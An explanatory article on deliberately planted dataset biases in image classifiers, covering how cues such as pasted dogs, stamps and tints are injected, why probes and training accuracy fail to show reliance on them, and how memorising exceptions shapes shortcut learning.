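# Measuring Whether Convolutional Networks Learn Deliberately Injected Dataset Biases

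## Planted biases, scene datasets and what a network could gain from them

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, took photographs of ten kinds of place, pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest, and trained an image classifier to name the places. They had first removed any photograph that already contained a dog, so the pictures of bedrooms, corn fields and other places had none. A classifier trained on these pictures can identify bamboo forests by recognising either bamboo or dogs, and the training labels don't favour either.

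A planted bias is a correlation between image content and the class label that an experimenter deliberately adds to a dataset. The content that carries the correlation, such as a dog, is the cue. Researchers have also planted hospital tags, coloured borders, tints and backgrounds, nearly always to test whether the trained network came to depend on them.

Researchers plant biases because nobody knows in advance what a network has learned from ordinary photographs. Many methods, including heat maps, are meant to show this, but ordinary photographs provide no known answer to check them against, and Yang and Kim warn that an explanation can make sense to a person and still be wrong. A planted bias provides part of the answer, because the experimenter knows what the cue is, which pictures have it and where it appears, and often has the same picture without it. Yang and Kim used this knowledge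 to check heat maps, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used it to check a training method meant to make networks ignore a colour.

A planted bias provides only a partial answer key. The experimenter knows for certain that the data contain the cue, but must establish separately whether the network learned it before using it to evaluate anything else.

### How a convolutional network learns from pictures

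A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In the first layer, small filters, each a few pixels wide, slide across the picture. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixel values under it by its own weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge or a spot of green. The sums form new grids, one per filter, and the next layer slides its own filters over those, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. A final layer turns the last grids into one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Because the network applies the same filters at every position, a dog on the left and a dog on the right produce similar responses, and changing a planted cue's position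 does little to prevent the network from detecting it.

The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a small batch of labelled pictures, computes how far its scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces this error. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. Nothing in the procedure refers to particular features such as bamboo. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) concludes that because training only minimises error, a network will learn shortcut features as long as they help. If a cue adds nothing to what the network already gets from the rest of the picture, using it does not reduce the error, so training gives little push towards it.

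Researchers keep some labelled pictures out of training and measure accuracy on those. This test can expose a network that has only memorised individual training pictures, but a network that recognises bamboo forests by their dogs can still score well if the held-out bamboo forests also have dogs. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to relying on ordinary test accuracy in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, and they score each network on several kinds of test picture. Three kinds of test set recur in the literature. In a same-bias test set, the cue appears with the label as often as it did in training. A cue-free test set omits the cue. In a mismatched test set, the cue points to the wrong class, as when the dogs appear in corn fields.

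### What Places contains

Yang and Kim's photographs came from MiniPlaces, a small subset of the Places collection. Both are scene datasets, in which each label names the kind of place shown rather than an object. In *Places*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) report 10,624,928 photographs in 434 categories, which they estimate cover about 98 percent of the types of place a person can encounter. The categories include even the smallest spaces a person can fit into, such as closets and showers.

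To fill the categories, Zhou and colleagues paired each category name with 696 adjectives ("messy kitchen", "sunny coast") and searched for the phrases on image search engines, which returned about 60 million images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged whether each image showed the named place. The default answer was no, because earlier work had suggested that more than half of the images would not match. Each batch included 60 control images with known answers, and Zhou and colleagues kept a batch only if the worker got at least 90 percent of them right. They later trained a classifier to find more candidates among the remaining images and sent those to the workers too.

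Places365-Standard, the version researchers commonly train on, has 365 categories and 1,803,460 training pictures. Each category also has 900 test pictures and 50 validation pictures, which are used for choosing settings during development. In 2016, the best of Zhou and colleagues' own networks named the place correctly on its first guess for 55.2 percent of the test pictures, and had the right name among its top five guesses for 85.0 percent. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels, since some photographs are halfway between a field and a forest, and the team found 53 pairs of categories that their workers mixed up. They concede that first-guess accuracy may be ill-defined for many scenes because several names can fit one picture.

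Where scene categories in Places overlap, a network makes errors that a planted cue could fix. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained only on scene labels, without object labels, developed internal units that detect objects. Objects are therefore already somewhat useful for scene classification before anyone pastes one into the images as a planted cue.

### Present in the data, readable from the network, relied on

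People discussing these experiments often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the cue is in the data, that someone can read it from the network's internal activity, and that the network relies on it.

Counting examples shows whether a bias is present in the data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, says an attribute correlates with a label when the probability of the label given the attribute differs from the label's overall probability. With ten equally large classes, the probability that a random picture shows a bamboo forest is 0.1, but it rises to 1 if the picture contains a dog. *UNMASK* adds that a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with a label.

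In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) built a very clean example of a planted bias. Each picture showed one coloured bar, and the task was to say whether it was horizontal or vertical. Ninety percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical ones were green. Despite this strong correlation, a simple network (without convolutional layers) ignored colour when trained on enough pictures, and gave the same answer when they switched only the bar's colour.

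The standard tool for reading a cue from a network's internal activity is a probe. Researchers freeze the network, record one layer's activity on many pictures, and train a separate, simple classifier to tell from that record whether the cue was present. A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the cue. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains that layers never add information about a picture; they only rearrange or lose it. If a probe detects a lion from a late layer, the information it used was already in the pixels.

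In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed networks that still had their random starting weights, using pictures of shapes in various colours and textures. A probe could read the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a network design from 2012. When they then trained networks to sort the same pictures by shape or by texture, so that colour was useless, the probe's accuracy on colour fell but stayed above chance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar result for sentence models, which encode linguistic properties that their task does not need. A probe that finds the dog in a trained scene classifier might therefore well have found it before training.

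Planted biases can also make a probe's results misleading. If dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a probe trained on those pictures to detect dogs can score perfectly by detecting bamboo. The probe needs pictures that show one without the other.

Reliance means that the network's output changes when the cue changes and all else stays fixed. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, write this in the notation of causal inference, where do(M = m) stands for setting a quantity M to the value m by hand instead of waiting for it to vary. A classifier f that receives an observation O uses M if

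P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values m₁ and m₂. They also prove, with a toy case, that a quantity can be readable and unused. Let the internal activity consist of two independent numbers, M and Z, and let the classifier answer by the sign of Z alone. A probe recovers M without error, yet setting M to any value whatever leaves every answer as it was. If M stands for the dog and Z for the bamboo, this is a network with a perfect record of the dog that it never consults.

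A failed probe is also inconclusive. Su and Zhang list three possible explanations: the information is missing, the probe is too simple to extract it, or the sample is too small for the effect to show. Evidence that a network relies on the information therefore has to come from changing something and observing the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, includes such intervention tests among the checks it recommends for probing results.

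### Four ways of planting a bias

Pasting in an object is the best way to plant a bias in a scene dataset. Yang and Kim cut dogs and other objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They scaled each cutout to between a third and a half of the scene picture and placed it at a random position. Goyal and colleagues later used the same materials with a single object at one fixed size and place, to keep unrelated randomness out of the measurement. However, a pasted object hides whatever was behind it, and its edges can look unlike anything else in the photograph, so a network might respond to the pasting rather than to the dog.

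Stamping text or colour onto the picture takes less work and mimics accidents in real data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the hospital tag "MGH" to hand X-rays of children before puberty, in a task where the network had to predict bone age. They also tried vertical stripes and a blurred background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes adding a patch to a varying share of the dog pictures in a set of small photographs, then adding it to ships to test whether the network would classify them as dogs. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) uses a coloured border four pixels wide, with one colour for each of ten classes.

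Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted both a small coloured square in the upper left corner and a tint over the whole picture. The square imitates the markers and borders found in photographs of skin lesions, and the tint imitates the overall differences between images from different sites or devices. An experimenter can cover the square without altering the object, but the tint affects the object too.

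A bias can be planted through the choice of background when the label names something in front of it. The best-known case is Waterbirds, which *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes along with several similar datasets. Waterbirds takes birds cut out of one collection and lays them over water or land scenes from Places. The background matches the type of bird 95 percent of the time in training and 50 percent in testing. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly placed items of clothing on small photographs. This method can't be used with a scene dataset, because the background is the class.

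The remaining way to plant a bias is to select which photographs go into the training set, without altering any of them. Kim and colleagues sorted 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats by hand into bright, dark and other. Their first training set had only bright dogs and dark cats (10,047 pictures), and another had only dark dogs and bright cats (6,738). They also made two sets of celebrity faces, one with only women under 30 and men of 40 or over, and the other with the ages reversed.

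More recently, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) planted a bias in a dataset of fireboats and lifeboats. It used a detector for jets of water to select training pictures, keeping only fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one, which left 1,406 pictures. The test pictures kept their natural mix, including fireboats without a jet.

Of the four methods, resampling gives the most realistic images and the least control. The images have no pasted edges, but the dataset has no matching image of the same fireboat with its water off. Other features can also vary with the chosen attribute, just as a set of young women and older men differs in more than age and sex.

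### Settings and controls

An experimenter who plants a bias chooses how strong to make it. Dembinsky and colleagues made the cue match the class in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the pictures; with ten classes, chance is 10 percent. Kim and colleagues coloured handwritten digits in shades drawn from around a mean colour for each digit, so a wider spread of shades gives a weaker bias. Park and colleagues laid a texture over each photograph. They varied how often the texture matched the class and also varied its opacity, from 15 to 50 percent, which separates how informative the cue is from how visible it is.

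For the informativeness they give a formula. If each of K classes has its own cue and the cue matches the class with probability p (and otherwise comes at random from one of the other classes), the cue carries

log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(K − 1))

bits of information about the label. With ten classes a perfect cue carries 3.32 bits. By the same formula a cue that matches 95 percent of the time carries 2.88, and one that matches half the time only 0.74. The middle setting in an experiment can be much weaker than its percentage suggests.

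The number of classes that share the cue can also vary. Yang and Kim made ten versions of their dataset, with the dog in one class, then in two, and so on up to all ten, where it no longer helps identify the place. The cue's size and position matter too. A cue that always sits in one corner is easier to learn than one whose position varies, though a convolutional network handles such variation well, for the reason given above.

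The most useful control is a twin, a second network with the same design and training but without the planted correlation. Adebayo and colleagues compared such pairs and tested whether each network relied on the cue. They added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, then counted how often the answer switched to that class. They classed a network as reliant on the cue if more than 85 percent of its answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did. Dembinsky and colleagues trained their twin on pictures made the same way, by pasting clothing on photographs, but without the correlation, so any effect of the pasting itself shows up in both networks. They also repeated the training from several random starting points, since two networks can differ by chance.

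A check that takes less work is to add an irrelevant dummy to half the pictures of every class, so that it doesn't predict the class, and run the same test on it as on the real cue. Goyal and colleagues did this with digits and measured an effect of 0.003, where the maximum in that design was 0.2. A large effect would probably have meant that their measurement was faulty. In a scene dataset, the natural dummy is a second object, pasted at the same size as the dog into every class equally often. If removing it affects the network as much as removing the dog does, the effect comes from the editing.

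### What the cue alone is worth

How much could a network gain from a planted cue if it looked at nothing else? Take an invented example with 1,000 kitchens and 1,000 offices, and paste a red umbrella into a share p of the kitchens and a smaller share q of the offices. The best rule that uses only the umbrella is to answer "kitchen" when there is one and "office" when there is none. It is right on a share p of the kitchens and on a share 1 − q of the offices, and because the classes are equally large, its accuracy is the average:

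(p + 1 − q)/2

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 kitchens and 1,000 offices, and a rule labels every image with an umbrella a kitchen and every other image an office. If umbrellas appear in 95 percent of the kitchens and 5 percent of the offices, the rule gets 950 of each right, an accuracy of 95 percent. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, it gets 600 of each right, or 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The accuracy depends only on the difference between the two shares. With umbrellas in 99 percent of the kitchens and 50 percent of the offices, the rule is right only 74.5 percent of the time, even though nearly every kitchen has an umbrella.

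These figures are a baseline for judging a network's accuracy. A network that scores 95 percent on a same-bias test set in the 95 and 5 version may have learned nothing about kitchens. In the 60 and 40 version, it could not reach that score using the umbrella alone. A network that follows the umbrella rule can also be recognised by its results on other test sets. It answers "office" for every cue-free picture, which is right half the time, and it gets every picture wrong in a fully mismatched test set.

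A real network also sees the rest of the picture, so how much it gains from the umbrella depends on how well it can already identify the room from the stoves and desks. Suppose a picture contains an umbrella, but everything else in it favours "office" by ten to one. In the 95 and 5 version, the umbrella favours "kitchen" by nineteen to one. If the experimenter chose at random which kitchens and which offices got umbrellas, the two sets of odds multiply, and "kitchen" wins by 1.9 to one. In the 60 and 40 version, the umbrella favours "kitchen" by only 1.5 to one, and "office" stays well ahead. An ideal classifier would weigh the evidence this way, but a trained network may give the umbrella more or less weight. The calculation still helps explain why Goyal and colleagues planted their object in bathrooms and showers, which they chose because those were their two most confusable classes. When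 the classes were easy to tell apart, their networks ignored the object.

With more classes, the accuracy of a rule that uses only the cue depends on whether each class has its own cue. If each does, as in Dembinsky and colleagues' pictures, the rule scores p. If only the bamboo forests contain a dog, a dog-only rule gets every bamboo forest right and guesses among the other nine classes for everything else, so it scores 20 percent overall, against 10 percent for blind guessing. If the dog appears in three of the ten classes, the rule still scores 20 percent, but it has to guess among three classes whenever there is a dog, so most of the gain on bamboo forests disappears. An experimenter who plants a cue in one class should therefore check that class's accuracy, because the average over all ten can hide most of the effect.

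This arithmetic can't establish whether using the cue would be a mistake. A shortcut is a learned rule that works on data like the training data but fails once the planted or accidental correlation no longer holds. A genuine feature is image content that bears on the class itself, and still does when that correlation is gone. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar distinction based on whether a signal has any meaningful connection to the process that generated the data, and they add that deciding this takes knowledge of the subject. It takes no expertise to see that a hospital tag has no bearing on the age of a hand, or that a pasted dog has no bearing on whether a scene shows bamboo. A stove in a kitchen is harder to classify because stoves are part of what makes a room a kitchen.

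## Training accuracy, test accuracy and overfitting as evidence

The quickest check on whether a network has learned a planted bias is its training accuracy, the share of the training pictures it classifies correctly. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) used this check. They had built a method that turns heat maps into lists of concepts, such as "hour" or "yellow", and needed networks with known biases to test it on. So they planted biases in PA-100K, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and trained networks to classify the people in 49,000 of the pictures as male or female.

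In one version of the dataset, pictures of women carried a printed date and pictures of men carried a date and time. In another, every picture carried a date, printed in white for women and yellow for men. A third version had no text, but every man faced the camera and every woman faced away. Balayn and colleagues used two convolutional networks, Inception V3 and VGG16, that had already been trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then continued training (fine-tuned) both networks on the biased pictures.

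The researchers computed the training accuracy to verify that the networks had learned the biases. They took a value close to 1.0 as a sign that the network had fitted its training pictures almost perfectly, "probably thanks to the bias", which they considered easy to learn.

A network could also reach the same accuracy by using hair and clothing, which help to tell the men from the women in these photographs, or by memorising individual pictures. In two further versions of the dataset, the planted rule wasn't especially easy to learn. In one of them, the women's pictures had either a date alone or a date with both a time and a city name, while the men's had a date with only one of the two. If both variants were equally common in each class, neither the time nor the city name predicts the class by itself, and the network has to combine them. A network could miss this rule and still fit the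 training pictures.

Balayn and colleagues' method recovered the stamps from the heat maps, but that can't confirm that the networks had learned the biases, because the experiment was meant to test whether the method could be trusted. The training accuracy was the only independent check in this argument.

### Training a network until it overfits

A network overfits when it does better on its training pictures than on new pictures of the same kind. The overfitting gap is its training accuracy minus its accuracy on a test set with the same bias. *CHIME*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Biswas, 2022), proposes explaining image classifiers through the causal effects of concepts that crowd workers name in heat maps. To test this method, Biswas biased several small datasets and deliberately overfitted two networks, Inception V3 and the much smaller SqueezeNet, by fine-tuning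 them for long enough to skew them towards the biases.

Two of the datasets came from a collection of kitchen utensils photographed on plain backgrounds. To create a colour bias, Biswas chose pictures so that dinner cutlery lay on black, fish slices on olive and teaspoons on yellow. This left 173 pictures, only 23 of them of dinner cutlery. To create a shape bias, Biswas used 297 black-and-white silhouettes of the same kinds of utensil. Biswas deliberately included a few pictures in both sets that broke the pattern, such as fish slices on a blue and white background.

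The remaining dataset had 266 pictures of ants, bees and mantises from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that many networks misclassify. The insects are often small and surrounded by other things. Biswas expected the networks to learn from the surroundings, and called this a negative set bias.

Biswas set aside a tenth of each dataset for validation and made no test set, explaining that the aim was to overfit the networks rather than measure their accuracy on unseen data. Training continued until accuracy reached 95 percent, except for Inception on the insect pictures, which reached only 74 percent even after 3,600 passes through the data. Without a test set, the gap between training and test accuracy could not be used to measure overfitting. The validation pictures could hardly have replaced a test set, since a tenth of the colour dataset is about 17 pictures, with perhaps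 two showing dinner cutlery.

Biswas concedes that making a network overfit, or making it sensitive to certain features, does not guarantee the expected behaviour, and writes in the thesis's discussion of limitations that "there is no way to ratify what the model has learned".

This uncertainty makes the results hard to interpret. For Inception trained on the colour bias, the five strongest concepts for teaspoons included yellow, and those for dinner cutlery included black and bronze, all of which Biswas had planted. The five for fish slices included blue, which came from the few pictures meant as noise, but not olive or green. For SqueezeNet trained on silhouettes, Biswas reports that the explanation method did not detect the planted shapes. Either the method missed a bias that the network had learned, or it correctly found none, and an accuracy of 95 percent is consistent with both.

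The silhouettes are also a problem because a teaspoon's shape is a good reason to call it a teaspoon, so a network that learned the shapes had learned a genuine feature. In the insect pictures, nobody had paired particular objects with particular insects. Inception's strongest concepts there included a plastic box and a notebook for ants, a camera and a bicycle for bees, and a dog and a clock for mantises. Biswas counts these as successes in uncovering the negative set, but they could equally be details of single photographs that the network had memorised, as one would expect from long training on 266 pictures.

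### Fitting labels that have nothing to do with the pictures

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how well networks can memorise. They took CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced each label with a random one, so that the labels no longer depended on the images. One picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". They then trained the same networks with the same settings as with the original labels.

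A small version of Inception reached 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR10 with random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78 percent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, its training accuracy was also 100 percent, but its test accuracy was 85.75 percent. AlexNet reached 99.82 percent training accuracy and 9.86 percent test accuracy with random labels. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures, roughly as many as Balayn and colleagues' pedestrian dataset, so the size of that dataset does not prevent memorising.

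Zhang and colleagues trained a network on more than a million ImageNet pictures with random labels from 1,000 categories, and it reached 95.20 percent training accuracy. That is just above the level at which Biswas stopped training on fewer than 300 pictures. The network still reached about 90 percent with regularisation, which is meant to discourage overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the CIFAR10 photographs with random noise, and the networks fitted that too. Fitting random labels took only slightly longer than fitting true ones, so an experimenter watching the training accuracy climb would have seen little unusual.

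These results show that networks can memorise their training data, but not that they always do. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that the same networks that can fit meaningless labels still do well on new pictures when trained on real labels. A network with perfect training accuracy may therefore have memorised its training data, learned something general, or done some of both.

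Random labels remove any general relation between picture and label, but a network trained on them can still learn properties of the pictures themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) fine-tuned such networks on different pictures. Depending on the set-up, they learned faster or more slowly than networks without that earlier training. A network that had memorised every scene in a biased dataset might therefore respond internally to the pasted dogs without using them as a rule for predicting labels.

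### Why learning a planted bias produces little overfitting

Training accuracy does not show whether a network learned an injected bias. Neither does the size of the overfitting gap, which is the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on held-out pictures.

A network overfits when it uses details that don't carry over to new pictures, which makes its training accuracy higher than its test accuracy. A planted cue still works on test pictures drawn from the same biased dataset. Suppose the cue points to the correct class in a share p of the pictures in both sets. A network that follows only the cue scores p on both, so there is no gap, apart from chance differences between the sets. If it also memorises the training pictures where the cue is wrong, its training accuracy rises to 1 while its test accuracy stays at p. The gap is then 1 − p, which shrinks as the planted bias gets stronger.

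In the previous section's example, umbrellas appear in 95 percent of the kitchens and 5 percent of the offices, so the umbrella cue gives the right class for 95 percent of the pictures. Three networks could all reach perfect training accuracy on this dataset in different ways. The first uses only the umbrella and has memorised the exceptions in the training set. The second has memorised every training picture and guesses on new ones. The third uses stoves, desks and other furniture, which give the right class for 90 percent of pictures whether or not they have an umbrella, and it has memorised the training pictures where this fails.

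| Accuracy (percent) | Follows the umbrella | Memorised every picture | Goes by the furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same-bias test set | 95 | 50 | 90 |
| Cue-free test set | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Fully mismatched test set | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Overfitting gap | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Cue-removal drop | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The network that relies on the umbrella has the smallest overfitting gap of the three. The largest gap belongs to the memoriser, which has learned no general rule about umbrellas, so a large gap is not a reliable sign of a learned bias. The umbrella network also has the best held-out accuracy, and it would be the right one to choose if all future pictures came from the same source.

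*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models, there is a trade-off between the error on data like the training data and how closely the model's output follows the spurious feature. Relying on the feature can therefore improve ordinary test performance.

A drop from training accuracy to accuracy on cue-free pictures also doesn't show by itself that a network relied on the cue. In the table, accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent for both the umbrella follower and the memoriser, but the memoriser would have failed on any new picture, with or without an umbrella. Only the same-bias test set separates the two, because its pictures are new but still have the cue. The cue-removal drop therefore compares two held-out sets and leaves out training accuracy.

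Breaking the cue-free score down by class can also help, because the follower and the memoriser have the same average but make different errors. Without umbrellas, the follower predicts "office" for every image, so it gets every office right and every kitchen wrong. The memoriser should get about half of each class right, unless it happens to favour one of them. This works because only one class has a cue. If the offices had a cue of their own, such as a red ball, a network that found neither cue could predict either class.

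When the cue is never wrong, as with Yang and Kim's dogs in the bamboo forest or Balayn and colleagues' stamps, there are no exceptions to memorise. A network that follows only the cue then scores 100 percent on both the training set and a test set with the same bias. In Balayn and colleagues' experiment, testing on held-out pedestrians with the same kinds of stamp would have exposed a network that had only memorised its training images, because it would have scored about 50 percent. To separate the effect of the stamps from that of hair and clothing, they would also have needed a twin network trained without the planted correlation. If the twin recognised 90 percent of new people correctly and the biased network recognised 100 percent of stamped ones, the stamps would be the likely source of the difference.

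### Telling datasets apart

In one kind of experiment, held-out accuracy alone provides most of the evidence that a classifier has learned dataset bias. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed "Name That Dataset", a game in which a classifier predicts which research dataset a photograph comes from. If the datasets were fair samples of the visual world, the classifier could do no better than chance. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with much larger and more varied collections.

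Their main test used YFCC, which has 100 million pictures from Flickr, and two sets of captioned pictures from the internet, CC with 12 million and DataComp with a billion. They trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, on a million pictures from each dataset and tested it on another 10,000 from each. It identified the right dataset for 84.7 percent of the held-out pictures, compared with 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

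The result hardly depended on the choice of datasets or network. Liu and He added three more datasets and tested all 20 combinations of three from the six. Accuracy was above 62 percent every time and above 80 percent in 16 cases. The older AlexNet reached 77.8 percent on the original three, and a ConvNeXt with only about 7,000 weights reached 72.4 percent. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who had unlimited time to browse the labelled training images, averaged 45.4 percent.

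To test whether the networks could have done this by memorising, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three "pseudo-datasets" drawn at random from YFCC alone. No pattern separated the three sets, so the network could only memorise which pictures belonged to each. With up to 10,000 pictures in each set, it reached 100 percent training accuracy but scored about 33 percent on held-out pictures, which is chance.

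They also found that making training harder affects the two tasks in opposite ways. With 100,000 pictures in each pseudo-dataset, training failed because there was too much to memorise. It already failed at 10,000 when they used data augmentation, which randomly crops, recolours or blends the training pictures so that the network rarely sees the same version twice. With the real datasets, more pictures and more augmentation both improved held-out accuracy. Augmentation raised it from 43.2 to 72.4 percent at 10,000 pictures per dataset, and from 76.8 to 84.7 percent at a million.

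An experimenter who has planted a bias can also use this difference. Adding more pictures should make training harder if the network is memorising, but should improve its accuracy on new pictures if it has found a shared rule. Biswas randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures, which may partly explain why Inception never exceeded 74 percent on the insects. Random cropping can also weaken a planted bias during training by cutting off a cue near the edge, such as an umbrella or a date stamp.

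Liu and He's held-out accuracy shows that the network learned something that distinguishes the datasets, but not what it learned. They suspected traces of image compression, so they blurred the pictures, added noise, changed the colours and lowered the resolution, for both training and validation. Accuracy fell but stayed high, at 68.4 percent even for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The features the network had learned were also somewhat useful for recognising objects. Liu and He write that the concrete forms of the bias remain largely unclear.

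In a planted-bias experiment, the experimenter knows the cue, but the label names a kind of place, so a network can score well on held-out kitchens by recognising kitchens without using the cue. Liu and He did not know which cues their networks used, but they could dismiss this possibility because their labels named only the datasets, so any pattern that predicted the labels was a bias by definition.

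An experimenter could copy their arrangement with a planted cue by taking photographs of kitchens only, assigning each one at random to class A or class B, and pasting umbrellas into 95 percent of A and 5 percent of B. If a network then scores 95 percent on held-out pictures, it must have used the umbrella, since nothing else in the pictures predicts the class. This would prove that the network can detect the umbrella and learn a rule from it, but not whether it still relies on umbrellas when it can also use stoves and desks.

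### Following the cue and memorising the exceptions

The umbrella follower in the table applies a rule to most pictures and memorises the rest. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training picture, and test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. They concluded that the networks learned the signal that remained in the labels and fitted the noise by brute force.

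In a dataset with a planted bias, the exceptions are correctly labelled pictures in which the cue matches the wrong label. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how accuracy on such exceptions changes as networks grow. A model is overparameterised when it has more than enough adjustable weights to fit every training example. They used Waterbirds, described in the previous section, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond people from others. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so gender works as a cue even though nobody planted it, and blond men are the exceptions.

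Sagawa and colleagues divided the pictures into four groups by label and cue, and recorded the error in the worst group. They gave the small groups extra weight in training so that all four counted equally. On CelebA, their narrowest network misclassified 12.4 percent of the worst group in training and 25.6 percent in testing. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60 percent of the worst group in testing. The average test error fell as the networks got wider, so the rise in worst-group error could not be seen from the average alone.

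A simpler classifier trained on features from a fixed network showed the same pattern on Waterbirds. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6 percent, from a small model that made training errors. Models that fitted the training set perfectly did no better than 42.4 percent.

Without extra weight on small groups, worst-group error was high at every model size, so small models aren't safe from planted biases in ordinary training. The results show only that the extra weight stops helping once a model can memorise the examples in those groups.

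A large model could recognise the genuine feature and memorise the remaining examples, but Sagawa and colleagues propose that it relies on the cue because training favours solutions with less to memorise. In the kitchen example, with 2,000 training pictures, the umbrella rule leaves 100 pictures to memorise and the furniture rule leaves 200, so training would favour the umbrella rule. If umbrellas appeared in 60 percent of the kitchens and 40 percent of the offices, the umbrella rule would leave 800 pictures to memorise, and training would strongly favour the furniture rule.

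They make the argument exact for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Some of its inputs are pure noise, and it can use these to memorise individual examples. Among all classifiers that fit the training set with a fixed margin, training ends up (apart from overall scale) at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, written ‖w‖². When the cue is very reliable and the genuine feature is noisy, there is a classifier that uses only the cue and the noise with

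‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_exceptions / s

while every classifier that uses only the genuine feature and the noise has

‖w‖² ≥ c · n / s

Here n is the number of training examples, n_exceptions is the number in which the cue is wrong, s is the size of the noise, and a, b and c are positive constants. The first expression grows only with the number of exceptions, while the second grows with the size of the whole dataset, so the classifier that uses the cue has the smaller weights if exceptions are rare enough. Sagawa and colleagues extend this to classifiers that use both features, and prove that under these conditions a sufficiently overparameterised classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group.

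Two further experiments support the explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise in artificial data, larger models no longer did worse on the exceptions. On CelebA, they discarded pictures from the larger groups until all the groups were equal, so that a network relying on the cue would not have fewer examples left to memorise than one relying on the intended features. Although only 3.4 percent of the training data remained, a large network trained on it misclassified just 15.1 percent of the group it did worst on.

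This account also explains the order of the gaps in the table. Memorising pictures raises training accuracy but not accuracy on new pictures, so a solution that needs less memorising tends to have a smaller overfitting gap. If training favours such solutions, we should expect a network that has taken the shortcut to have a small gap.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) examines the same mixture during training. In its artificial data, each example has a genuine feature that always indicates the class and a cue that agrees with the class 90 percent of the time. The cue is five times larger in scale, so the model learns it first. The experiment has two versions, which differ only in whether each example also has its own random details.

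Without such details, the model relies on the cue at first, gets the exceptions wrong, and has to shift to the genuine feature to fix them. It then classifies new examples correctly. With the details, it can memorise the exceptions instead. Once the training error reaches zero, training no longer shifts the model towards the genuine feature, and it keeps following the cue on new examples. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for a linear model as the number of examples grows. Training accuracy approaches 100 percent in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a model that relies entirely on the genuine feature from one that relies entirely on the cue.

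Every photograph has details unique to it, so the second version is closer to real image datasets. In ordinary training on CelebA, Bayat and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 95.6 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2 percent, even though they chose the best model using the validation set's group labels.

They also measured memorisation directly, using a score called self-influence. A training picture's self-influence is the probability the network gives its correct label after training with that picture, minus the probability after training without it. Retraining the network once per picture would take too long, so they estimated the scores with a method called TRAK. In Waterbirds, the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, had higher scores than birds on their usual backgrounds.

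Self-influence could distinguish the three networks in the kitchen example without any new test pictures. If the network that relies on the umbrella is always confident, its scores would be near 1 for the exceptions and near 0 for everything else. The network that memorises would score about 0.5 for every picture. The network that relies on the furniture would have high scores for one picture in ten, spread evenly over pictures where the umbrella predicts the label correctly and pictures where it doesn't. Real scores are estimates and will be less tidy. A group can also score high because its pictures are difficult for some unrelated reason.

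*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is a more recent replication that covers a wider range of biased datasets. It trained ordinary classifiers and chose among them by overall validation accuracy, as most practitioners would. The networks often had perfect training accuracy on the exceptions but did poorly on new ones. In one case, accuracy averaged over the groups was about 50 percent and worst-group accuracy was almost 0, which means that the network got nearly every ordinary picture right and nearly every exception wrong. The group average tended to be higher where the correlation was weaker and there was only one group of exceptions.

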